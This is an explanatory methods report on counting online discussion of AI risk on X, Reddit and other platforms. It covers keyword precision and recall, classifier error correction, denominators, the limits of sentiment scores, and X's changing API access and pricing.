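# Measuring AI risk discussion on X, Reddit and online forums with limited data access

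## What a count of online posts can show

AI risk discussion means posts, comments and videos about serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Researchers, campaigners and journalists count these on social media platforms and forums, mostly to find out whether people are talking about AI risk more than before.

AI risk seems to have been a small part of online discussion about AI before ChatGPT. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) used 300 tweets, collected over three weeks in April and May 2019 by searching for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". One researcher sorted them by hand. Only 172 were about artificial intelligence, and eight of those, about one in twenty, dealt with existential risk. The tone of news coverage shifted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on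 AI* (2024) compares 200 sentences containing danger-related language from before the release to 200 from after it. One annotator judged that AI itself was the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and a second annotator's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase seems to come from sentences about fraud and other misuse, which is a broader subject than loss of control or extinction.

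Counts of news articles don't measure posts, and researchers lost their means of counting posts in the same months of 2023 in which discussion of AI risk surged. On 2 February, Twitter, which became X that July, announced that free access to its data would end a week later (Hendrix, 2023). The open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs followed seven weeks after the announcement. On 31 May, one day after the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction, The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) described the company cutting academics off. Reddit also restricted free access. Many long series of post counts therefore stop or change source in those months. Three years later, Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, still saw a growing mismatch between the demand for independent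 evidence about platforms and researchers' ways of getting it.

### Counts, shares and engagement

Twitter ended free use of its API (application programming interface), the channel through which a program requests data from a platform. A researcher's program might request every public post that contains a given phrase between two dates, and the platform's server sends back the posts or, on some services, only a count. The platform decides which requests to answer, for whom and at what price. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Post-Post-API Age* that companies built most of these channels for commercial customers, with public-interest research as a side benefit. They borrow the phrase "independence by permission" to describe the position this leaves researchers in.

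Such requests produce two kinds of series. A count series gives the number of matching posts, C, per day, week or month. A share series gives C/N, where N is the number of all posts on the same platform in the same period.

The number of posts in a category can rise while its share of all posts falls, so reporting only one of these figures can mislead. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of how online creative communities talk about generative AI, tracks several categories of conversation. Community engagement grew from 19 posts in April 2022 to 106 in October, but its share fell from 26.4% to 6.4%. These figures imply a total of about 72 posts in April and about 1,650 in October, so the total grew roughly 23-fold while community engagement grew between five- and sixfold.

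The choice of N also matters. In that study, N is conversation about AI literacy, not everything the communities posted. When discussion of AI in general is growing fast, AI risk can shrink as a share of AI discussion while growing as a share of all discussion. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that scenarios of societal collapse and existential threat, a somewhat wider category than AI risk, fell from 1.9% of posts in that Reddit community in the early period to 1.3% by April 2025. Nearly everything posted there already concerns AI, so we can't tell from the drop whether Reddit as a whole discussed AI risk more or less.

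The third term, engagement, covers the reactions a platform records for a post or video, such as views, likes, replies, reposts, votes and watch time.

### Posts, writers, readers and worriers

A count of posts over time measures only how many posts were written, not how many people wrote them, saw them or are worried about AI. A claim that "AI risk talk doubled this month" could refer to any of these four numbers.

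The number of posts can stay the same while the numbers of writers and views change greatly. In an invented example, 1,000 people each write one post about AI and extinction in one week, and 20 people each write 50 posts in another. Both weeks have 1,000 posts, but the second has 98% fewer writers. If each post in the first week got 40 views, the total would be 40,000. If one writer in the second week had a large following and got 2 million views for a single post, that week's total would be at least 50 times higher. None of these figures shows how many people came away worried in either week.

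Real platforms look more like the second week. The Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation, matched survey respondents to their Twitter accounts in the summer of 2021 and found that the most active quarter of US adult users produced 97% of all tweets by US adults, including retweets and replies. On Bluesky, a newer network similar to Twitter, *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) finds an average of 3.16 posts a day per active user, but most users post rarely and a few post several hundred messages a day. Dividing a post count by the average therefore gives a poor estimate of how many people wrote the posts. Counting distinct accounts alongside posts is safer.

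Readers of charts of post counts tend to overestimate how many people wrote the posts. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared survey participants' guesses with earlier data on severely toxic Reddit comments. About 3.1% of active accounts had posted such a comment, and those accounts had written 33.3% of all content on the platform, toxic or not. Participants guessed 38% for both figures, so they were close on the volume of content but overestimated the number of accounts by a factor of about twelve. The study was about toxicity, but there is no obvious reason why readers shown a steep rise in posts about extinction would do better.

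Reach is even more uneven. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) compared randomly chosen X users with the accounts those users retweet. Between June and October 2024, the random users received an average of 104,000 impressions each (an impression is one showing of a post to a user), with a median just under 5,000. For the retweeted accounts, the average was 56.7 million and the median 3.8 million. One post by a retweeted account can get more impressions than thousands of posts by random users. Reach per post also changes over time. Over those five months, impressions per tweet on links to right-leaning news outlets rose about 2.5-fold among the retweeted accounts and stayed flat in the random sample. The study could not determine whether X's ranking system, user enthusiasm or advertising caused the rise. A similar rise for AI risk posts would look like growing public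 interest to anyone tracking only views.

A post's view count also doesn't show how many people read it, because one person can account for several views and a view may last only as long as it takes to scroll past. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over safety in September 2026, his post on X passed 100 million views, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*. The same article gives X's daily active mobile users as 125 million in January 2026. It is unlikely that a number of people equal to four-fifths of that daily audience read a resignation thread.

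The direct way to find out how many people are concerned is to ask them. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023), a polling company, asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov suspected that its wording had encouraged worry, so it repeated the poll with changes meant to correct this and got 46% again. In later polling by YouGov (2025) the figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Gallup (2026) asked a broader question, and the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good also fell and then rose, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

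Differences in wording also make polls hard to compare. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September 2026, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, compared with YouGov's 43%. Some unknown part of the difference comes from the wording, because "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end of".

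### Marker events

A handful of dates serve as reference points for any series on this subject.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: date of the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, asks AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
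- 30 May 2023: the extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic on X. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct.

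GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, shortly before the pause letter, which is dated 22 March but reached the main media on 28 March. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) uses tweets from the two weeks on either side of the later date. Its "before" period starts on 15 March, so it probably contains a lot of reaction to GPT-4. A monthly series cannot separate the two events because both fall in March.

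Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023. Two months earlier, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A comparison of post counts from September 2026 with those from July or August therefore uses a baseline that was already raised.

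### Who uses each platform

Researchers and executives at the AI labs argue in public on X, so it has posts by the people who make AI news, but Axios notes that they are a tiny subset of its users. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 21% of US adults say they ever use X, and 10% say they use it daily. Reddit, used by 26%, sorts its discussion into communities by topic, which makes it easier to see where a conversation takes place. Its users are disproportionately young, male and educated. About four in ten college graduates use it, compared with 15% of adults with a high school education or less. YouTube, used by 84%, comes closest to covering the whole population, and it shows public view counts and comments, though not who watched. Anyone can collect Bluesky's stream of public posts, but only 4% of US adults use the network, and they lean Democratic. The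 specialist forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum hold years of long posts on AI risk, almost all by people who already take the subject seriously. Most of these series exclude Facebook (71%), Instagram (50%), TikTok (37%) and private group chats.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) collects results from three surveys that show how much this kind of selection can matter. The surveys put the extinction statement to different groups in identical words. In a national poll of US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Among 89 people who chose to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard, 93% agreed before it began. The surveys' dates also differ, so the gaps are not purely due to who answered, but a platform's users select themselves much as the event's audience did.

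The people who post can also change while the people who visit stay much the same. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two large national election surveys to weight X's users by how often they said they posted. In 2020 Democratic voters led in posting by about 45 percentage points. By 2024 Republican voters were slightly ahead, a swing of some 50 points. Democrats had mostly stopped posting but kept visiting, so the user base as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic.

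This could seriously distort a count of posts about AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals on X now read more than they post, as Törnberg found with Democrats, a count of posts there would miss much of the growth in concern.

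## Turning posts into a count of AI risk discussion

To count AI risk discussion on a platform, a researcher chooses search terms, runs a query, removes duplicates and reposts, classifies the remaining posts, checks the classifications against a hand-labelled sample and divides the count by a denominator. Errors at any step can be larger than the change over time that the researcher is trying to detect.

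The researcher also needs to define AI risk discussion before counting it. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that definitions still matter when a language model does the labelling, because the model applies whatever definition it is given. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts down to 575,000 about AI harms. Their rules include a hypothetical harm only if the post clearly expresses distress such as anxiety or dread, so they exclude a calm argument that AI could end humanity. Of the posts they kept, 45% carry a label for user frustration. The dataset suits their purpose, but its size does not show how many posts discuss extinction or loss of control.

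### Choosing the terms

A short list of specific terms finds few irrelevant posts but misses many relevant ones. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, measured this for posts about AI in general on r/teenagers, a Reddit community. A language model picked out 297 candidate posts from one month, and hand-checking confirmed 152 of them. A strict keyword list found 33 posts, all among the 152. Its precision (the fraction of matched posts that are relevant) was 100%, and its recall (the fraction of all relevant posts that the query finds) was 21.7%. Zhu then added the bare word "AI" and product names such as Copilot and PolyBuzz, which lowered precision to 91.5% and raised recall to 85.5%. Both figures are probably too high, because Zhu tested the new list on the same 297 posts used to choose the added terms. The recall figure also leaves out relevant posts that the language model missed.

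A query for AI risk usually requires both an AI term and a risk term. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched Wall Street Journal articles this way, using 33 AI terms and 139 risk words. Shen accepted "AI" only in capitals, to exclude the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai", and left out "LLM" because it is also a law degree. The query still produced false matches, such as an article about Harvard's endowment that mentioned threats to university funding and, separately, a "beneficial use" of AI. In Shen's review of 360 matched articles, 165 (46%) discussed a harm from AI. The review used the articles most typical of each topic, so 46% is only a rough guide to precision. Precision may be higher for posts, since a tweet has less room than an article to mention both AI and an unrelated risk.

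No published test seems to give error rates for the terms most closely tied to the AI risk debate, so the table is based on how those terms are ordinarily used.

| Term | Irrelevant posts it brings in | Relevant posts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "AI safety" | Parental controls on chatbots, driver-assistance systems, cameras that check for hard hats | Posts saying AI will kill everyone, by people who don't know the field's name |
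| "alignment" | Car wheels, spines, page layout, political parties, role-playing games | Posts about "rogue AI", "misaligned" models or losing control |
| "doomer" | Pessimism about climate or the economy, a meme about gloomy young men | Worried people describing their own views, who seldom use the label |
| "p(doom)" | Very few, mainly jokes about sport or elections | Nearly everyone outside AI circles, and spellings such as "pdoom" |

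Requiring "AI" next to "alignment" removes posts about wheels and spines, but keeps posts from designers asking about alignment in Adobe Illustrator, whose files end in .ai. Many posts containing "doomer" mock the idea of AI risk. They belong in the count because they are still about AI risk, but they don't show that their writers are worried. "P(doom)", shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, is probably the most precise of the four terms and has the lowest recall. A series built on it would mostly track how much insiders post.

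Product names need the same care. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced "gemini" with "google gemini" because "gemini" is also an astronomy term. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) used broad terms such as "bot", "robot*" and "big data", which returned 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. Those terms suited a study of everything people mean by AI, but a count of AI risk posts based on them would need heavy filtering.

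### Running the query and removing repeats

Some services return only the number of matching posts, so researchers can't filter the posts afterward and must rely on the query alone to select relevant ones. X's *Post Counts* describes a service that gives this number per minute, hour or day. To estimate the query's precision, researchers have to fetch a separate sample of posts through search. X warns that the counts may not match search results exactly, because search applies extra compliance filtering.

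Queries for full-archive counts are also limited to 1,024 characters, or 4,096 for enterprise customers. Shen's two lists would exceed 2,000 characters once joined with "OR", so a non-enterprise customer would have to shorten them and lose recall. The capitals rule would also fail on any service that ignores case.

Whether to include reposts depends on whether the count is meant to measure how widely posts spread or how much people write. If 50,000 people repost one resignation thread, a count that includes reposts rises by 50,001 instead of one. X's query language can exclude reposts. Quote posts, in which a user adds a comment to someone else's post, are harder to handle. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, labelled only the user's own comment and ignored the quoted text unless the user endorsed it. A keyword query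 would miss a comment such as "everyone should read this" above a post about extinction.

Removing duplicates can also undercount discussion. The same text posted by one person in five communities is arguably one post, but when a thousand supporters of a petition post identical text, each of them has chosen to post it. Counting distinct accounts helps to distinguish these cases, although bots make the count less reliable.

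Minimum length requirements also remove posts. Rowe and colleagues dropped Reddit posts under 50 words. The tweets Anthis and colleagues collected average 24 words, so applying the same minimum to X would probably discard most of the data.

### Classifying what remains

Topic clustering groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, without any instruction about what to look for. Shen sorted the matched articles into 18 topics and dropped four in which few of the reviewed articles concerned AI risk. By the review's numbers, this raised the relevant fraction from 46% to 56%. Shen then matched the topics to an existing list of AI risk categories, which worked less well. The matching assigned a topic about students, schools and universities entirely to "malicious actors and misuse", and gave no topic any weight for AI system safety and failures, the category closest to loss of control.

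This kind of grouping tends to miss rare subjects. Rowe and colleagues had a language model build categories from their Reddit posts, and the categories only partly covered AI pursuing its own goals. The dataset contained posts on the subjects the categories missed, but too few to form separate categories. Finer clusters may help. The method Anthis and colleagues used can produce 100 or 200 topics before they lose coherence, compared with 10 to 20 for the older method Shen used. Even so, clustering is better for exploring a set of posts than for counting a small subject within it.

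Embedding similarity selects posts by how close their meaning is to a description of the subject. A model converts the description and each post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. The researcher keeps the posts closest to the description. In *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds* (2026), a study of climate discussion, people judged the five closest Bluesky posts and the five closest adverts on Meta's platforms for each theme. They rated 73% of the posts and 60% of the adverts at least partly relevant. Lower-ranked results would probably be relevant less often.

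Embeddings do much better with a classifier trained on labelled examples. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) looked for Reddit discussion of Make America Healthy Again, a US health movement. Keywords alone also brought in posts about guns, because "shot" can mean a vaccine or a gunshot. The trained classifier reached a precision of 0.982 and a recall of 0.974, which the study attributes partly to the subject being easy to distinguish from other topics. AI risk is probably harder to distinguish, since posts about AI taking over office work share much of their vocabulary with posts about AI taking over the world. Training these classifiers also takes work. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) trained a separate one for each social group it studied, on about 1,500 posts each, to remove posts that used a keyword in the wrong sense, such as "black" as a colour.

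A large language model can instead check each post against a written definition. Zhou and colleagues used one to cut 62,783 items about language models and health to 21,773. On a hand-checked sample, it scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, for deciding whether an item was relevant. It scored 0.74 for deciding whether the item discussed a risk, which is the judgement a count of AI risk posts depends on. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Rowe and colleagues spent $2,632 to filter 5.75 million posts, or about 46 cents per thousand.

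The published figures come from different subjects and test sets, so the table can't rank the methods.

| Method | Study and task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict keywords | Zhu, AI on r/teenagers | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Refined keywords | Zhu, same task | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Language model | Zhu, same task | 0.51 | Not measured |
| Topic clustering | Shen, AI risk in news | 0.56 of reviewed articles | Not measured |
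| Embedding similarity | *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds*, climate themes on Bluesky | 0.73 in the top five | Not measured |
| Classifier trained on embeddings | *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a health movement on Reddit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Language model | Zhou and colleagues, whether risk is discussed | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Language model | Rowe and colleagues, AI harms on Reddit | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Researchers can combine the methods to save money. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) first filters posts by their words, then filters the remaining posts by their embeddings, and sends those that pass both filters to a language model. It sets the word filter loosely enough to keep every post already known to be relevant, and the embedding filter to keep 99% of them. For AI risk, the known examples should include posts by people who don't use the field's jargon, or the filters will discard similar posts.

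### Correcting the count

With precision and recall in hand, a researcher can correct the count. Matches × precision gives the number of relevant posts found. Those are only a fraction of all relevant posts, and recall is that fraction, so:

true count = matches × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a query returns 1,000 matches with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. It has found 600 relevant posts, which are half of all relevant posts, so the true count is 1,200.

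Vocabulary drift changes recall from month to month. Suppose people start using new words and recall falls from 0.5 to 0.4, while precision stays at 0.6. With the same 1,200 relevant posts, the search now finds 480 of them and returns 800 matches in all, down from 1,000. The chart shows a 20% fall even though the amount of discussion hasn't changed. The old correction gives 800 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 960, which is also 20% too low.

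The keywords that find relevant posts can change quickly. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) collected posts about an image generator released by OpenAI. The word "openai" often found relevant posts in the first two weeks but did so less and less afterward, and the study switched to a different set of keywords. Zhu checked the r/teenagers list against posts from June 2025 and applied it to everything from January 2023 to July 2026, so its recall at the start and end of that period is unknown. It is safer to label a new sample every few months and, when new terms turn up, add them to the list and rerun it over the whole period.

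Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires looking for relevant posts among those the query rejected. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that their model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. They found 35 relevant posts in the first group and one in the second, and 35 out of 36 gives their recall of 0.97. But this calculation weights the two groups equally, and the model rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts is relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, so recall is nearer 0.8. This estimate is also uncertain, because a second relevant post among the 50 rejected ones would have lowered it to about 0.66.

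Precision moves as well, even when the query and the vocabulary stay the same. In the example above, 400 of the 1,000 matches are irrelevant. If AI risk posts triple to 3,600, the query finds 1,800 of them plus roughly the same 400 irrelevant ones, and precision rises from 0.6 to 0.82. Someone still using 0.6 would get 2,640 and report a 2.2-fold rise. *AuAu* (2026), a study of language models' political leanings, uses a formula that avoids this:

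true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the fraction of irrelevant posts that the classifier accepts, and it should not change when discussion of the subject surges. For a rare subject, it has to be tiny. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one post in 1,000 is relevant and the classifier accepts one in every 1,000 irrelevant posts. About half of the accepted posts are then irrelevant, and with a recall of 0.9 the measured share of relevant posts is 90% too high. Estimating a rate this small takes thousands of hand-labelled irrelevant posts, so it is usually easier to narrow the pool with keywords first and measure the classifier's error on the posts that remain.

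Pournaki and Olbrich corrected their shares more directly. Their language model labelled 34.2% of 17.7 million German tweets as antagonizing, or treating an opponent as an enemy. On 1,000 hand-labelled tweets, the model overstated the share by 1.5 percentage points, so they subtracted that and reported 32.7%, plus or minus 2.5 points. An error margin based only on the number of tweets would have been about 0.02 points. After the first few thousand posts, labelling more posts by hand therefore improves accuracy far more than collecting more of them.

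They reuse the same 1,000 tweets throughout their monthly series and assume that the model's errors never change. But the errors differed between groups. The model understated the share of antagonizing tweets by 2.6 points among right-leaning accounts and overstated it by 7.9 points among accounts with no assigned leaning. If the mix of people posting shifts, as Törnberg found on X, a single correction will no longer be accurate.

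A correct total is weak evidence that a classifier works, because its errors can cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a language model called Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of the tweets in a test set were hateful, which was exactly the true figure, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. If the true share fell to 20%, the same error rates would produce an estimate of 33%, so the measured decline would be less than half the real one.

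### Finding a denominator

Calculating the share of posts over time also requires N, the total number of posts, and a change in N can account for much of a change in the share. AI posts made up 0.43% of submissions to r/teenagers in 2023–2025 and 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Zhu, a 2.5-fold rise. The number of AI posts per month grew by only about two-thirds, from 259 to 430. The rest of the rise came from a fall in total submissions, from about 60,000 a month to 40,000.

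X, Reddit and YouTube don't seem to publish regular totals of posts. X's counts service returns only the number of posts that match a query. Anyone can count the posts in Bluesky's public stream, and researchers with an archive of a single Reddit community can count everything in it, as Zhu did. Elsewhere, researchers need a proxy for the total number of posts.

One option for the denominator is the number of posts containing a common word unrelated to AI. If AI risk matches stay at 1,000 a week while posts containing "breakfast" fall from 50,000 to 40,000, the ratio rises by 25%. This tracks the true share only if "breakfast" appears in a constant share of posts, so it is better to use several words and check that they move together. Searches for these words need the same language and repost settings as the main query. *Scalable AI-Driven Analytics for User Engagement and Stance Detection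 on Social Media* (Seneviratne, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) used 30 everyday words to collect a baseline of ordinary YouTube videos. Of those words, "cooking" and "song" would also work in a monthly denominator, but "Christmas" and "thanksgiving" would not, because their use is seasonal.

The volume of all AI posts is easier to get, but it has the same limit as the r/ChatGPT figures. It also grows as companies add "AI" to product names and adverts, which lowers the share of AI posts about risk even if the number of risk posts stays the same.

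### Why sentiment scores don't measure concern

Many studies also score posts from negative to positive, but a fall in the average may not mean that worry about AI is growing, because the score often measures something else. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, defines sentiment as the writer's stance towards a particular AI system. Someone furious that a new chatbot is worse than the old one counts as negative, even if they have no fear of AI. Zhou and colleagues scored emotional tone and separately labelled whether each item discussed risks.

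You can't tell which side a writer is on from their tone, either. Seneviratne and colleagues analysed about seven million YouTube comments on conspiracy videos and found that engagement went together with negative sentiment and support for the theories. "I'm sick of these pathetic doomers" is very negative but expresses no worry about AI risk, while "I'd put extinction at 20%" expresses worry in a nearly neutral tone.

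Sentiment tools that score individual words can misread sarcasm. An invented example is "Great, can't wait for the superintelligence to thank us for our service. Amazing work, everyone." Such a tool would rate this post as positive because it contains "great", "thank" and "amazing", although the writer is probably alarmed. If people joke more after frightening news, the average score could improve just as concern rises. Pournaki and Olbrich list irony, sarcasm and ridicule among the things that sentiment tools miss. Their labelling rules mark ambiguous sarcasm as neither antagonizing nor critical, which is cautious but undercounts the people who express themselves that way.

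Newer models may detect sarcasm better. Seneviratne and colleagues used one trained on social media posts and credit it with detecting sarcasm. Anyone counting AI risk posts can test a model for this by including plenty of sarcastic posts in the hand-labelled sample and reporting accuracy on them separately. The label should record whether the writer treats the danger as serious, whatever the tone.

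## Counting posts on X after the end of free access

Anyone with a payment card can now find out how many posts on X matched a query on any day since March 2006, for about a cent per month of data. This was once free for approved academics, and then required a subscription costing $5,000 a month or more until early 2026. Reading the posts to learn who wrote them and what they meant is much more expensive, and still costs about as much per post as it did under the subscription.

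### From free academic access to pay-per-use

Twitter opened its full archive to academics on 26 January 2021. According to X's *Changelog*, approved researchers could retrieve up to 10 million posts a month, compared with 500,000 for ordinary developers. On 24 June 2021, Twitter added a service that returned only the number of matching posts. Any developer could count posts from the last seven days, but only academics could count across the full archive. Twitter later opened full-archive counts to Enterprise customers, who negotiate their own contracts.

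The academic programme ended in 2023. According to Mehta (2025), in *X is testing a pay-per-use pricing model for its API*, the company replaced it with paid tiers, starting in March 2023 with tiers at $100 and $42,000 a month. It later added Pro, which offered full-archive search and 1 million posts for $5,000 a month. A university group that moved to Pro would have paid $60,000 a year for a tenth of the posts it used to get free.

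X began testing pay-per-use pricing for its API on 20 October 2025 and launched it on 6 February 2026, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's changelog. Customers buy credits in advance, and X deducts a set amount for each request or post. *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that only apps X considers for the public good kept free access. Other active users of the free plan got a single $10 voucher.

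The subscriptions continued for a while alongside the new plan. By late April, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) described the $200 and $5,000 flat rates as the previous system. Under X's terms, the new plan is for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications, and Duong notes that commercial users still need an Enterprise contract. The terms Duong quotes don't mention academic research, so a university may want to check with X before building a project on this plan.

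| Access | Who could search the full archive | Price | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic programme, 2021–2023 | Approved academics | Free | 10 million |
| Pro, introduced in 2023 | Any subscriber | $5,000 a month | 1 million |
| Pay-per-use, since February 2026 | Anyone who buys credits | $0.005 per post, $0.010 per count request | 3 million |
| Enterprise | Customers with a contract | $42,000 a month in 2023, now negotiated | Negotiated |

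X raised its pay-per-use cap during 2026, so some secondary sources give it as 2 million posts a month and others as 3 million. The cap was 2 million in June and 3 million per monthly billing cycle by 25 November, and X gives the same 3 million figure in its description of the Enterprise plan. The cap applies to posts retrieved through search, streams, timelines and similar services. X doesn't list count requests among the things that use it up, so a researcher who has reached the cap can probably still count posts.

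Sources also disagree about whether pay-per-use customers need an upgrade to search the full archive. Xpoz's *Understanding Twitter API Pricing Tiers and Alternatives* (2026), a guide from a company that sells X data, says these customers get only the last seven days by default and need an "access upgrade" for anything older. X describes full-archive search as available to pay-per-use customers and mentions no upgrade. The confusion may come from the term "self-serve". X's instructions for full-archive counts require "Self-serve" or Enterprise access, and Duong reports that "self-serve" is X's name for the pay-per-use plan. A pay-per-use customer can check by running a single full-archive count, which costs one cent.

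### How a full-archive count works

The researcher sends X a query, a start time, an end time and a choice of minutes, hours or days. A simple query for AI risk might be:

`(AI OR "artificial intelligence") (extinction OR "existential risk") lang:en -is:retweet`

This query matches English posts that contain at least one term from each bracket, and excludes reposts. X returns a count for each date and a total, but no post text or account names. The example in X's *Full-Archive Post Counts*, which counts posts by X's own developer account, shows 3 posts for 1 January 2020 and 5 for 2 January. Each reply covers at most 31 days. For a longer period, it includes a token that the program sends back to get the next 31.

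X's daily post counts run from midnight to midnight UTC, so an event can fall on a different date from the one in news reports. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, when it was already 9 September in UTC. The reaction therefore starts on the 9th in X's counts, and anyone who dates the announcement to the 8th would wrongly conclude that people took a day to respond.

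Counting the posts that match one query from 1 January 2014 to 30 November 2026, a span of 4,717 days, takes 153 requests at 31 days per request. In July 2026 X charged $0.010 for each full-archive count request, so the whole series would cost $1.53. Xpoz rechecked X's prices on 4 October and found the charges for reading and writing unchanged.

| What the researcher buys | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
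| Daily counts for one query, 2014–2026 | 153 requests × $0.010 | $1.53 |
| The same for ten everyday words, as a denominator | 1,530 requests × $0.010 | $15.30 |
| A sample of 200 posts from each of the 155 months | 31,000 posts × $0.005 | $155 |
| One million matching posts | 1,000,000 posts × $0.005 | $5,000 |
| The most that pay-per-use allows in a month | 3,000,000 posts × $0.005 | $15,000 |

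A million posts therefore costs the same as a month of the Pro tier did. People who need fewer posts or only counts save the most. The 10 million posts an academic could once retrieve in a month would now cost $50,000 and take four months to collect under the cap.

A count also lets a researcher work out what a download will cost before paying for it. If a query has 60,000 matches, downloading them all will cost $300. X doesn't usually charge twice for the same post within one UTC day, so it is cheaper to run overlapping queries on the same day and save the results.

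Resellers are cheaper still. Xpoz lists one at $0.15 per thousand posts. These companies rely on scraping and other unofficial methods, and Xpoz warns that their coverage may be incomplete and that access can change if X tightens enforcement. Their data is risky to use for a time series, because discussion will appear to rise if a reseller starts collecting more posts.

The third row of the table is the most useful for AI risk. As the previous section explained, a raw count needs correcting for precision, which changes over time. Checking 200 posts a month by hand would track precision reasonably well, but the posts have to come from the whole month. Search normally returns the newest posts first, so the first 200 results may all come from the last day. With counts by the minute, the researcher can instead pick minutes at random from the whole month, with each minute's chance proportional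 to its count, and read a post from each. These counts cost the same as counts by the day because each reply covers 31 days either way.

Long lists of terms are harder to handle. If a query exceeds the 1,024-character limit, splitting it in two and adding the results double-counts any post that matches both halves. Splitting a list of accounts doesn't cause this problem, because each post has only one author.

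### What the count leaves out

To count the people who wrote the matching posts, a researcher has to read the posts to get their authors' ID numbers, and reading only a sample is a poor substitute. Suppose 10,000 people each write ten posts. In a random sample of 200 of those 100,000 posts, nearly every post will have a different author, so it will look as though almost everyone wrote only once. Reading all 100,000 posts to count the distinct accounts would cost $500.

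The count also doesn't distinguish posts that warn of extinction from posts that mock the idea or advertise a film about it, but researchers can estimate the share of each with modest effort by labelling a sample by hand.

X warns that post counts and search results can differ because only search goes through extra compliance filtering. In X's developer documentation, compliance means keeping data in line with what users want and what is still on the platform. Search probably drops some deleted or hidden posts that the count still includes, though X doesn't say how many or for how long. If a count gives 1,000 posts and search returns 900, the researcher can't tell whether users deleted the other 100, made them private or lost them when X suspended their accounts.

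The gap can also bias the precision estimate. Suppose most of the missing 100 posts were spam from suspended accounts. The hand-checked sample can only come from the remaining 900, so it will make the query look more precise than it was for the full 1,000. The same query may return a different number a year later. Saving the results of every request with its date lets researchers measure that change.

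The count service also undercounts quote posts. According to X's *Building queries for Post counts*, it matches search terms only against the added comment, not the quoted post. X's live stream matches both, so a series collected from it will be higher for the same search terms.

On 4 May 2026, X moved search and counts to a new index, and keyword search results no longer include reposts, according to its changelog. The change probably applies to counts as well, since X lists the count services among those it moved. If so, someone who had recorded a count each month with reposts included would see a sharp fall in May even if people were posting as much as before. Rerunning the whole series after the change avoids this break, and excluding reposts from the start should avoid most of it. The later section on joining series covers how to repair a series when the old numbers can't be collected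 again.

The counts X shows with trending topics are no substitute because they include reposts, cover only the last 24 hours and appear only for topics with at least 1,000 posts. X added them on 19 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *X Release Notes*.

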